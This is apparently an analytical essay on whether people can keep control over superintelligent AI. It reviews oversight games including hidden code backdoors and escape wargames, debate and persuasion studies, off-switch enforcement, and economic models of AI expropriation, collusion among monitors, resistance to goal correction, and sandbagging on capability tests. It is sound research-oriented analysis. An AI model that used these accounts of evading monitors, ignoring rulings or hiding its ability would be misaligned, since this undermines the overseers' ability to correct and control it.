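This formula applies to ratings in one game. A system with much greater general ability might have little or no advantage in a simple game. Engels and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A person who goes first and always leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 cannot lose, even to a superintelligence. If people could make disputes this simple, the gap in intelligence would not matter.

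The researchers then had language models play four games that resemble oversight. They fitted lines to the results to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden enemy through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
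| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. The estimates also assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and every check has to work.

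These numbers are rough. The models date from early 2025 or before, they deceived because the researchers told them to, and the escapes took place in a story narrated by another model. Greater ability did not always help the deceiver. Stronger models wrote more flaws that worked, but they were no better at hiding them. In debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The results therefore give us reason to expect oversight to become harder as the gap in ability grows, but we can't use them to estimate how often a human court would be wrong about G and F.

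### Newer results on debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with people as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, so first answers were often wrong.

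Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI system that argued for one answer did not help, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

People can therefore learn from two AI systems that know more than they do, as long as the systems argue against each other. But after the debate, individual judges were still wrong about 42% of the time, and the best groups about 35%. A court could do better than volunteers who read six short messages, because it could demand documents, question both sides and take longer, but it would also face much more capable debaters than Claude Opus 4.5.

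Weaker, trusted AI models could judge instead, but debate helped them less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of models discuss their verdicts. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, an outnumbered member changed its verdict more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The opposite was true on panels of different models, so a court of AI judges should probably not consist of copies.

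*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that debate helps a weak judge only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Superintelligent advocates would easily meet that condition, but they might not use their knowledge to inform the judge.

Training through debate might also make AI systems more honest before they come to court. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), it makes models less likely to earn high scores without doing the task as intended. But in another experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, debaters learned to exploit the weaknesses of the judge who scored them.

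### Two persuasive advocates

The debaters in Carro's experiment were equally persuasive because they were copies of the same model. But F might be much more persuasive than G, and the judges could then favour F even when G had the better case.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions. They had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, and they earned more if they did well.

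The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had outperformed them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

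The AI systems seem to have won by providing more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A conversation with an AI system contained about 37 checkable claims, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

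A judge who heard G and F would therefore have trouble relying on how honest each seemed. Each could produce hundreds of claims and accuse the other of lying. If they were equally persuasive, their effects might cancel out and leave the judge to weigh the evidence. But Hackenburg and colleagues paired each listener with only one persuader, so their experiments do not show what happens when two AI systems argue against each other.

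In the study, the AI systems lost their advantage over debaters who had practised when they had to keep their messages as short as a debater's and write them as slowly. A court could similarly limit each side to ten pages and one reply, and give both sides equally able advocates. These rules would probably help with systems like those in the study. A superintelligence, however, might choose what to put in its ten pages much better than a person could, and a strict limit could also keep out evidence the judges needed. Neither rule would help if both advocates wanted to hide the same fact.

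Judges could also wait for the effect of talking to an AI system to fade before they ruled. Five to ten months after the conversations, that effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A delay that long could work in a dispute over a 30-year contract, but a winter shortage would be over before the court ruled.

### When checking is easy

Judges do not need to trust an advocate if they can check its answer themselves. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, many of them with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. Readers could rely on the checked results without knowing whether the model was honest, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

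The gap in capability therefore doesn't by itself prevent people from judging. Their ability to judge also depends on how much easier an answer is to check than to find, which varies greatly between the disputes that G, F and C might have.

| Question | What could settle it | Could people check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did F pay for last month's power? | Payment records | Yes, if C has not altered them |
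| Would F's timetable overload a power line? | A program that adds up the load on each line | Yes, if the limits for each line are right |
| Do the hospitals need 55 units? | The sum of each hospital's needs | The sum, but perhaps not the needs |
| Did F sabotage a transformer? | Logs and physical evidence | Sometimes |
| Would fewer homes have gone cold if G had bought more fuel in autumn? | A forecast of events that never happened | Rarely |
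| Do warm homes matter more than full shops? | What people value | No proof exists, but people may be the best judges |

A valid proof can still reach a false conclusion if its assumptions are false. If three hospitals report needing 20, 20 and 15 units, anyone can confirm that the total is 55. If an AI system then claims that one hospital exaggerated its need, a proof checker can't settle the dispute, because it can't find out how many patients are on that hospital's wards.

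The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on how to settle a dispute. A contract might state that F must deliver 500 tonnes of fuel by noon on Friday, that a sealed scale will weigh it, and that F owes one unit of power for each missing ten tonnes. A clerk could then judge whether F had met the terms. But F could meet them by delivering 500 tonnes of poor fuel, and a contract could not include a clause for every harm that two superintelligences might think of.

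The question about warm homes and full shops is unusual because G and F have no special authority to answer it, however intelligent they are. They might predict what people would choose, but people decide what they care about. But the judges would still need forecasts of what each choice would lead to, and they might have to rely on G and F for them.

### When people can't afford to enforce a ruling

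A court could rule correctly and still fail if enforcing the ruling would do too much harm. Suppose the judges discover that G has cut the households' guaranteed supply by 20 units, a loss of 60 points for the households, and order G to restore it. If G refuses, engineers can switch it off, but the hospitals depend on the grid that G runs.

Suppose households lose 10 points for each day without normal service, and the engineers restore the missing 20 units once they have the grid working without G. Switching G off is then worthwhile only if they can do this in less than six days. The grid company's original 200 engineers could restore service within a day, so households would lose only 10 points and the threat would be believable. The 20 who remained ten years later would need six months, and households would lose about 1,800 points. G could then ignore the ruling, because it could predict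 that people would rather lose 60 points by leaving it on than 1,800 by switching it off.

In Chin and colleagues' terms, people would still be able to switch G off but would no longer do it. The off switch could pass every test and still have no effect on G's behaviour. People might accept a longer outage if they expected G to make the same cut every winter, but a government would find it hard to let patients die this week to prevent losses over the next 30 years.

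Two kinds of preparation could make the threat believable again. Hospitals and homes with their own generators would suffer less from an outage. If generators reduced the harm from 10 points a day to 2, switching G off would be worthwhile for up to 30 days. The court could also use smaller penalties, such as taking away a tenth of G's computing power at a time. G gained 10 points from the cut, so a penalty would work if G lost more than that and households lost less than 60.

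The engineers and generators would have to be in place before the dispute, and they would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong. A grid company under pressure to lower its prices would be tempted to get rid of both. The calculation also assumes that the switch works. If G had copied itself to computers elsewhere, the court would need an enforcer that could find and stop the copies, and people would have to keep control of that enforcer.

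### How weak judges bind strong parties

Human institutions already do much of what, on this argument, should be nearly impossible. Judges with no medical training decide whether surgeons were negligent. Governments that command armies usually obey court orders, even though courts have no soldiers to enforce them.

A judge can rule on a surgeon's work partly because other surgeons can testify. They know as much as the defendant, often have no stake in the case, and risk their careers if they lie. The defendant also knows far more than the judge about operations but is no better at planning a deception or guessing what the judge will believe. A superintelligence would know more than the judge and be better at both. If the AI system running the power grid were on trial, the court could call other AI systems as expert witnesses, but it would need at least one that was as capable as the grid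 system and had no interest in the outcome. The court would have no such witness if every system that understood the grid also depended on the defendant for power.

A court can bind a stronger party when others accept its authority and can punish disobedience. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over White House tape recordings. He obeyed, and he resigned about two weeks later. The court could not have forced him, but Congress could remove him from office, and officials and voters accepted the court's authority. In 1832 the same court had ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land and that the state must free two missionaries it had imprisoned. The federal government did not make Georgia comply, and the state held them until the following January.

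A strong party obeys a weak court when it needs the cooperation of others who respect the ruling. Even if people had no power over G, F and C could press it to obey a human ruling by refusing to trade with it. F might do this to defend a ruling in its own favour, but it would have little reason to help enforce one that moved power from both F and G to households.

People might also stay in control without judging each dispute. Chin and colleagues point out that a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling every sheep, and that a delivery company can steer its drivers with rules and bonuses. People could write the rules, let AI judges apply them, and check a random sample of the rulings. Suppose AI judges issue 10,000 rulings a year and people study 50 of them closely enough to recognise any dishonest ones. If 5% of all the rulings were dishonest, people would have a 92% chance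 of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 were dishonest, the chance would be about 5%.

Checking a sample of an AI judge's rulings would protect people if the judge was often dishonest, but a clever judge could be honest in nearly every case and cheat only when the stakes were high. People would therefore have to examine the largest disputes themselves, including any over the electricity supply for a winter. In those disputes they would have the least time to decide and the most to lose by switching a system off.

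## Whether competition among AI systems would protect people

Rivalry between G, F and C might still give people some bargaining power, even if people could neither judge the systems' disputes nor safely switch them off. Each system would seek allies, customers and workers, and people could give their help to whichever one treated them best.

### Tipping the balance

Suppose two AI systems, F and G, each have 5 units of strength and people have only 1. Whichever system people join has 6 units and wins, so both systems should be willing to make concessions to people in return for their support. A small party can hold the same position in a parliament. In 1982 West Germany's Free Democrats, who had won 10.6% of the vote two years earlier, replaced the chancellor without an election by changing coalition partners.

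This works only if the systems are closely matched. If G has 3 units instead of 5, F can beat G and people together, so neither system has a reason to bargain for people's help. Even with 5 units each, F and G could make a deal with each other, since together they have 10 units against people's 1. West Germany's two largest political groups made such a deal in 1966 and governed together for three years, with the Free Democrats in opposition.

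If two AI systems, F and G, agreed to split 100 points equally, people could offer to help F take everything in return for 10 points, leaving F with 90 instead of 50. But G could offer people 20 points to change sides, and F could respond by going back to G. However the points are divided, some pair could do better by making a new deal, so the outcome depends on which promises are kept. The two AI systems might find it easier to make binding promises to each other than to people.

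People would also have to act together, because groups that joined opposite sides would cancel out each other's influence. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that personal AI assistants could help by finding partners, negotiating terms and checking in advance whether everyone would keep a joint promise. But an assistant that ran on F's software would give unreliable advice about whether to side with G. The essay concedes that a world of many powerful systems faces a continuing risk that one will attempt a takeover.

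### Taking a little instead of everything

Customers and workers could be useful to AI systems even when nobody is fighting. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, modelled a superintelligence that wants resources, gives no weight to people's welfare and is too strong for people to punish. In each period it can take everything people produce or skim off a part. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory and never come back. The model uses four quantities:

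- S is what the system gets in the period when it takes everything.
- T is what it gets in every period if it only skims.
- s is what it gets in every later period once people have fled.
- δ is the value it puts on a point next period, compared with a point now. It lies between 0 and 1.

Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the system. Taking everything is worth S now plus s in each later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good if

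δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is what the system gains today by taking everything, and the left side is what it loses next period, discounted for the delay. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the system must value next period at least two thirds as much as this one.

| Value of next period (δ) | Total from skimming | Total from taking everything |
|---|---|---|
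| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |

Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan. He also warns that designing AI systems to care only about the near future could backfire, since such systems have more reason to take what they can.

However, a system that could run indefinitely may still discount income from years when a rival might be in control. If F has a 40% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival, next year's income is worth at most 60% as much to it as this year's, and it does better to take everything now. Competition therefore gives people somewhere else to go, but it also makes each system less certain that it will still be in control to benefit from restraint.

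### What the model needs

Competition among AI systems can protect people only if they can switch from one system to another. That may be impossible when each system runs a different industry. A household that dislikes how G runs the grid can't get its electricity from F, which runs freight. It would need a second electricity supplier, so three systems that each monopolise one industry offer much less protection than three that compete in every industry. If the systems divided the world by territory instead, people would have a choice only if they could cross the borders. A system might prevent that, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after millions of its citizens had left.

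The systems must also not collude. They could agree to turn away anyone who fled, and they would meet many of the conditions that Drexler thought make collusion easier. Thompson argues that people would probably avoid the worst even if the systems did collude. A system that took everything would leave people with little reason to produce more, so its later income would fall even though nobody had moved. The same inequality applies, but s is now what the system can take from people who have stopped making an effort. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat taxes his subjects instead of robbing them because he benefits from their prosperity.

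Competition still affects how much the system takes. Suppose people produce 100 points when nobody taxes them and 1 point less for each percentage point of tax. A system with no rivals gets the most from a 50% tax. Production falls to 50 points, and the system and people get 25 each. If people could move freely to a rival that taxed them at 20%, they would produce 80 points and keep 64. Under these invented numbers, people avoid ruin either way, but competition leaves them with more than twice as much.

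In Thompson's bleakest case, a system has only one chance to take from people and no interest in what they produce afterwards. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves the system almost nothing to steal. If it wants more, it must pay in advance. For example, if buying goods is worth 20 points to the system and ignoring people is worth 12, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery. This argument comes from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

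A powerful system might force people to work instead of paying them. Thompson replies that even a slave-owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output enough. But that incentive protects workers only if they are expensive to replace. In the 18th century, many sugar planters in the Caribbean worked enslaved people to death and bought new captives because they found that cheaper than keeping people alive.

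Human output must therefore be worth more to the system than whatever could replace it. In the example, the system gets 10 points a period after people flee. Suppose it can fill the abandoned farms and factories with machines that bring it 60 points a period. The condition becomes 40δ ≥ 60, which no value of δ can satisfy. Patience now makes the system worse for people, because the more it values the future, the more reason it has to get the machines running as soon as possible.

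### When AI systems can do without people

Mohseni (2026) models this question of replacement in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, people and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy. The system's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people's work and institutions. It ranges from 0, where the system can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it does not need them.

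The model measures whether people end up better off than they were before AI. They can be better off with a smaller share of resources than they used to have, because AI makes those resources more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, if each unit is m times as productive in people's hands as before, people need a share of 1/m to be as well off as before. If m is 4, they need a quarter of all resources.

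If a system that does not care about people keeps everything, it works alone and produces a fraction θ of the maximum. If it gives people a share x in return for their help, it works at full productivity with the remaining 1 − x. It gains from the exchange only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never give people more than 1 − θ. People who need a share of 0.25 can therefore get it through exchange only while θ is below 0.75. This assumes that 0.25 is also enough to keep them working.

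| Independence (θ) | Most the system would give people | Enough for people who need more than 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

The system's capability does not appear in this condition, because a system that becomes ten times as productive gets ten times as much from people's help but would also produce ten times as much alone. In this model, greater capability hurts people mainly if it also makes the system more independent, an effect Mohseni assumes but does not prove.

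Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose θ is 0.5 and people will keep working for a share of only 0.05. A system with all the bargaining power could give them just that, if they would be no better off without an agreement. If several systems compete for their help, their share could rise to 0.5. At θ = 0.9, however, competition can't raise it above 0.1, because it doesn't increase the systems' need for people's help.

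If AI made resources 20 times as productive in people's hands, they would need a share of only 0.05, so 0.1 would be more than enough. Mohseni accepts that economic growth could let people live on a small share in this way, but argues that technology can reduce their need for land, food and energy only up to a point, and that a fully independent system with no concern for people has no reason to give them even a small share.

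People may have a second kind of leverage, the ability to cause damage if bargaining fails. If they could destroy 30 points of a system's output, that would be 30% of the total when the system produces 100 points, but only 3% when it produces 1,000. At θ = 1, people who need a share of 0.25 would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of the system's output. If peace rested on this threat alone, the system would also have a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

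### AI systems could play people off against each other

People could lose their leverage even while AI systems still needed them. Suppose G can buy transformers from any of ten countries. Each country would rather sell cheaply than lose the sale, so they bid the price down until the winner is hardly better off than the losers. Mohseni proves that when identical groups can each supply what an AI system needs, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the system needs the input. The AI system then benefits from competition among people, which is the reverse of the original hope.

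Sellers do better if they control a chokepoint, something the buyer cannot get elsewhere. In Mohseni's example, 5% of the population controls something an AI system depends on, such as chips. This group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the system cares nothing for anyone. For everyone else to stay better off, the system must care about them a good deal even when θ is only 0.5. The gap is partly due to Mohseni's assumption that most people have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. But in reality, too, if a few people became very rich by supplying AI systems, people could be better off on average even though most were worse off.

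A group that controlled a chokepoint would also depend less on its fellow citizens' taxes and work. Mohseni cites research showing that states that depend little on taxes tend to be less accountable to their people. This is a human example of the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment.

Thompson's and Mohseni's results are compatible. Thompson assumes that a system loses something valuable when people flee or stop working, and asks whether the system is patient enough to avoid that loss. Mohseni asks what happens as the loss shrinks. Both results are theorems about simplified situations, and neither establishes the value of θ for any real system or when θ would approach 1.

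### Comparative advantage

The best-known argument that human work will keep its value applies even if people are no better than AI at anything. Suppose G needs repair plans, and an hour of its computing can produce either 100 of them or designs worth 1,000 points. A person can write 20 repair plans in a day but no useful designs. Writing those 20 plans itself would take G 12 minutes of computing, in which it could produce designs worth 200 points. G therefore gains by paying the person anything less than 200 points for the plans.

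Economists call this comparative advantage. People should do the work where their disadvantage is smallest, so that AI systems can spend their time where their lead is greatest. Thompson uses this idea to explain why a superintelligence might leave mining to people. In the example, the person's work becomes more valuable as G gets better at design, because each minute of G's time is worth more.

The argument depends on G having a limited amount of computing. If G can buy another hour of computing for 5 points, it can replace the person's 20 plans for one point, so it will offer the person at most one point for them. According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that limits on computing could preserve well-paid jobs for most people. But Smith allowed for one exception. If energy can be turned into computing, starving people to run more AI might be profitable.

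Working animals also had a comparative advantage in something when tractors and lorries arrived. Most horses and mules in the United States still disappeared, because farmers could buy more machines and no longer wanted to use land to grow feed. Unlike horses, people own property, vote and can organise, but these powers come from law and politics, and comparative advantage does not protect those powers.

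Comparative advantage could still matter for many years. Factories and power stations take time to build, so AI systems might be short of computing power long after they surpass people at every task. During that time people could earn high wages and might wrongly conclude that their position is secure.

### A model in which nobody trades

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models trade between people and powerful AI systems. Each participant spends a fixed fraction of its money on its own products and the rest on products from other people or systems. It gets back the money it spends on others' products only if someone buys from it.

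Suppose a person and an AI system hold one unit of money between them. The person gets 10 points of benefit for each unit spent on home-made goods and 18 for each unit spent on the system's goods, while the system spends all its money on the person's products. If the person buys only home-made goods, the person eventually holds all the money and gets 10 points per round. If the person buys only from the system, each holds half the money on average, so the person gets 9 points per round and is worse off despite buying the better product. Buying from the system benefits the person only if its goods are at least twice as good as the home-made ones. Cai and colleagues prove that two participants will not trade in any equilibrium unless each can at least double its benefit per unit of money.

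The paper then considers two powerful AI systems and two people, where the systems offer every buyer better value than the people do. In every equilibrium, the systems buy nothing from people, because they get better value from themselves or each other. People buy nothing from the systems either, because the money they spent would never come back to them. The two groups therefore have separate economies, and people get no economic benefit from superintelligence.

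This result depends heavily on prices staying the same. If money drained out of the human economy, people would normally cut their prices until some of their products became good value for an AI system. The model rules that out by fixing how much benefit each unit of money buys. It also treats each seller's output as a single kind of product, which removes the specialisation behind comparative advantage. Even if two separate economies formed, they would still use the same land and energy, and the model leaves out the possibility that one side takes these from the other. The result is best read as a warning that the quality of a seller's products is not enough to show that both sides will gain from trade.

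### Why an independent system might leave people alone

An AI system that needs nothing from people may also have little reason to hurt them. Mohseni attributes this argument to Barnett (2024), who adds that it would take few resources to satisfy people who care only about consumption. If F could build everything it wanted in places where nobody lived, people could keep what they had before AI, even without an agreement.

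Suppose people occupy land worth 5 points to F, and F would lose 8 points in effort and damage by taking it. F would do better to leave them there. If a more capable F would lose only 1 point, it would gain 4 points overall by taking the land. The argument that F would leave people alone is strongest if its goals require limited resources or it has better alternatives, such as plenty of energy elsewhere. The argument is weaker if more resources always help F meet its goals, because people's land would eventually be worth taking too. F could also deprive people of resources without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for food and electricity in an ordinary market.

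Thompson suggests another way for people to protect themselves from a self-sufficient system that harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. They could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But such a system might have no use for anything they could offer.

People may also want to be able to correct AI systems. This interferes with a system's goals more than leaving people with food and homes does, because a system whose goals are changed may fail to achieve the ones it has now. Mohseni also shows that the better this correction works, the more a system must care about people to accept it. An AI system could therefore have good reason to treat people well but still refuse to let them change its goals.

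### Rights for AI systems

The law could try to give AI systems a reason to keep trading with people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) worry that AI systems with human-level abilities will pursue goals that people do not share, and that this could lead to violence. They describe the present relationship between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack (the forum essay *Beyond Control* reproduces their table of payoffs).

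As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Suppose a hospital offers G extra computing in return for better forecasts. Without these rights, G has no reason to believe the offer, because the hospital could take the forecasts and keep the computing. If G could enforce the contract and keep what it earned, both sides could make small deals and gradually have more to lose from a war.

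These rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth. G could use its earnings to buy chip factories, which might be among the few things it still depended on people for. A government could limit what AI systems may own, but stricter limits would give them less reason to value the arrangement.

The proposal protects people least from superintelligences. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which, in a passage Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni's model supports the same conclusion, because the gains from trade with people approach zero as θ approaches 1. Giving a system rights cannot make it value trade from which it gains nothing.

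Property law might still survive if AI systems needed it among themselves. Mohseni reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people could live on income from what they own, as long as every party accepted the same law. G and F might each prefer a rule against theft and worry that an exception for people's property would encourage other exceptions. This is one way several AI systems could help people more than a single system would. But the systems could write a rule that protected only AI systems. If people could no longer enforce the law themselves, they would depend on an enforcer that cared about them, or on systems built to obey the law.

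### War between people and AI systems

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers what could happen before any system becomes that powerful. He applies Fearon's explanations of war to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that together have roughly as much power. He thinks war would be unusually likely, because neither side could judge the other's strength well and AI capabilities could grow suddenly. Some possible compromises would also change the balance of power. For example, allowing a system to improve itself a little would make it stronger before the next negotiation, while an off switch would make people stronger.

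Goldstein adds that two sides at war may both want to limit the fighting, but each needs to expect the other to respect the same limits. He describes the choice with the following payoffs, listing people's result first and the AI systems' second.

| | AI systems fight a limited war | AI systems fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| People fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| People fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

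Limited war is best for both people and the AI systems. But either side does better by fighting a total war if it puts the chance that the other will hold back at less than 50%. Human enemies have sometimes settled on limits that both could recognise, such as a border or a ban on gas. Goldstein, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, calls these focal points, and many of them might not exist in a war with AI. AI systems may have no civilians to spare in return for human civilians, and people might be unable to attack a data centre in a city without killing the city's residents.

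His remedies include trade, clearer differences between civilian and military AI systems, and giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests building systems with very different designs, so that they would have trouble organising against people. That would support the hope that people could set rival systems against each other. But it might conflict with his proposal to make AI systems process information more like people do, so that both sides would agree about who was likely to win.

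Goldstein limits his argument to systems of roughly human-level power. He says models of strategic conflict stop being useful when one side is so much stronger that it has no more reason to bargain than people have to bargain with ants. His paper is therefore most relevant to a transition period, when people could still do serious damage and might be tempted to attack before they lost the ability.

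### Whether caring systems would survive

If neither trade nor threats protected people, they would depend on AI systems caring about them. Mohseni calculates how much weight a fully independent system must put on people's welfare before both sides can be better off together than apart. If people need a quarter of all resources and the system can produce 10 points from those resources, the minimum weight is about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rises to 0.975 at 100 points and 0.997 at 1,000. The exact figures mean little because they depend on how one measures each side's welfare. The rise towards 1 depends on the assumption that the system's appetite for resources keeps growing faster than people's need for them. If the system could be satisfied, less care would be enough.

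Competition could work against this care. A system that leaves resources to people has less to invest in its own growth, so less generous systems may gradually replace it. The outcome depends on whether misaligned systems, meaning those that keep everything for themselves, lose enough when someone catches them. Mohseni's calculation uses three numbers:

- x is the share of resources that an aligned system leaves to people, here 0.1.
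- σ is the share of its resources that a misaligned system loses if caught, here 0.5.
- q is the chance that monitors catch it, here 0.4.

A misaligned system loses 20% of its resources on average (σ × q = 0.2). An aligned system gives away 10%, so misaligned systems shrink as a share of the population.

This can change if the monitors are AI systems drawn from the same population. Misaligned monitors do not report anyone, so the chance of being caught falls as misalignment spreads. If a fraction z of the population is misaligned, the average loss is only 0.2 × (1 − z).

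| Misaligned share of population (z) | Average loss when misaligned | What an aligned system gives away | Which type spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.1 | Aligned |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.1 | Neither |
| 70% | 0.06 | 0.1 | Misaligned |

Misaligned systems take over if they make up more than half the population and die out if they make up less, even though the penalty for being caught is the same in both cases.

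How quickly this would happen depends on how fast the systems grow. Suppose misaligned systems start with a tenth of all resources, nobody catches them, and they grow by 10% a year, while aligned systems give away a tenth of their gains and so grow by 9%. The misaligned systems would need about 240 years to control half of all resources. If the misaligned systems doubled every year and the aligned ones grew by 90%, it would take about 43 years. Giving away some of their gains would not alone ruin aligned systems quickly, though a system that cheated or attacked others could take over much sooner.

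Developers could also favour aligned systems by retiring the others, much as farmers choose gentle animals for breeding. Mohseni counts retirement as a penalty. The comparison with natural selection is therefore most worrying if AI systems come to copy and finance themselves, because developers would then have less control over which systems survive.

### Using leverage while it lasts

If these arguments are right, people should track how much AI systems still depend on them, as well as how capable the systems are. A government could measure how much of the work of making chips, generating power and repairing data centres still required people. If that share fell from 60% to 20% in five years, people would know they had little time left to agree on better terms.

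Promises from AI systems are worth most if people obtain them early. Suppose people now get 50 of the 100 points that the economy produces. Further AI development would raise the total to 200, but people expect that a stronger system would leave them only 20, so they should stop development and keep their 50. Both sides would prefer a deal in which development continued and people received 60, but the system must be able to bind itself to that deal before it becomes stronger. Mohseni proves that if it can, people will stop development only when no deal to continue would leave both sides better off. It is hard to find a promise that a more intelligent system could not later escape. People would also get worse terms if they sought the promise after losing the power to stop development.

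Mohseni's calculations show that people can wastefully stop development more often when a system cares about them somewhat than when it doesn't care at all. In one example, they did so in 65% of the cases he examined when the system put no weight on their welfare, and in 86% when the weight was 0.8. At that weight, the system treated people so well in the first period that they had more to lose by going on. Once the weight reached 0.998, they stopped wastefully in none of the cases.

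People would also need a good rule for deciding when to stop a system. If a government halts any system that proves highly capable, every capable system has a reason to do badly on the test. For example, if continuing is worth 100 points to a system, hiding its ability loses it 10 points, and the test exposes 30% of the systems that hide, then hiding gains it 60 points on average. An aligned system might hide too, if it believed it could do good by continuing. A rule that also considered safeguards and how much the system depended on people would give it less reason to deceive the testers.

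Control over chips or other chokepoints would protect most people only if those people had a say in how it was used. One company or country with sole control might use it for its own benefit. But if 20 countries each sold chips independently, AI systems could buy from whichever asked for the least in return. The countries would need to agree on terms of sale and stop members from undercutting them. This is difficult even among people, and members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, have often produced more than they agreed to.

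Monitors should come from outside the population they watch. With the numbers above, outside monitors that caught only 25% of misaligned systems would impose an average loss of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which is enough to keep the aligned systems ahead no matter how many others have become misaligned. Monitors from inside the population start out catching 40% of misaligned systems, but they fail once more than half of the population is misaligned. People could use older AI models that they had already studied, or models from another developer. These would also need to be good enough at recognising misalignment, because even perfectly loyal monitors would not be enough if they caught fewer than 20% of misaligned systems.

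Slower development would give people more time to take these steps. Goldstein proposes limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow, and in particular preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. In 2026, according to Constantin's article, OpenAI's leaders called for a similar limit, on how much smarter than people AI could get. A slower pace could also help preserve competition, because a lead of a few months matters much less when power doubles slowly.

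The main objection is that those who slow down may fall behind those who do not. Suppose two countries start level, with AI systems that double in power every four months, and one country slows its systems to a doubling every eight months. After two years, the other country's systems will be eight times as powerful as those of the country that slowed down. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists a related fear, that the United States could lose its advantage if China caught up, among the reasons people give for preferring a single leading project.

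This objection is strong against one country slowing down alone, but much weaker against an agreement that both countries can check. Such an agreement would have to cover hidden data centres as well as known ones, and would become harder to enforce if better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. A slowdown would also delay benefits such as new medicines or cheaper energy. It would be more useful if governments used the time to train engineers who could run the grid without AI, install backup generators and secure a share in the control of chips. If they instead let such engineers go and closed the alternatives to AI, people could have less leverage at the end of the slowdown than at the start.
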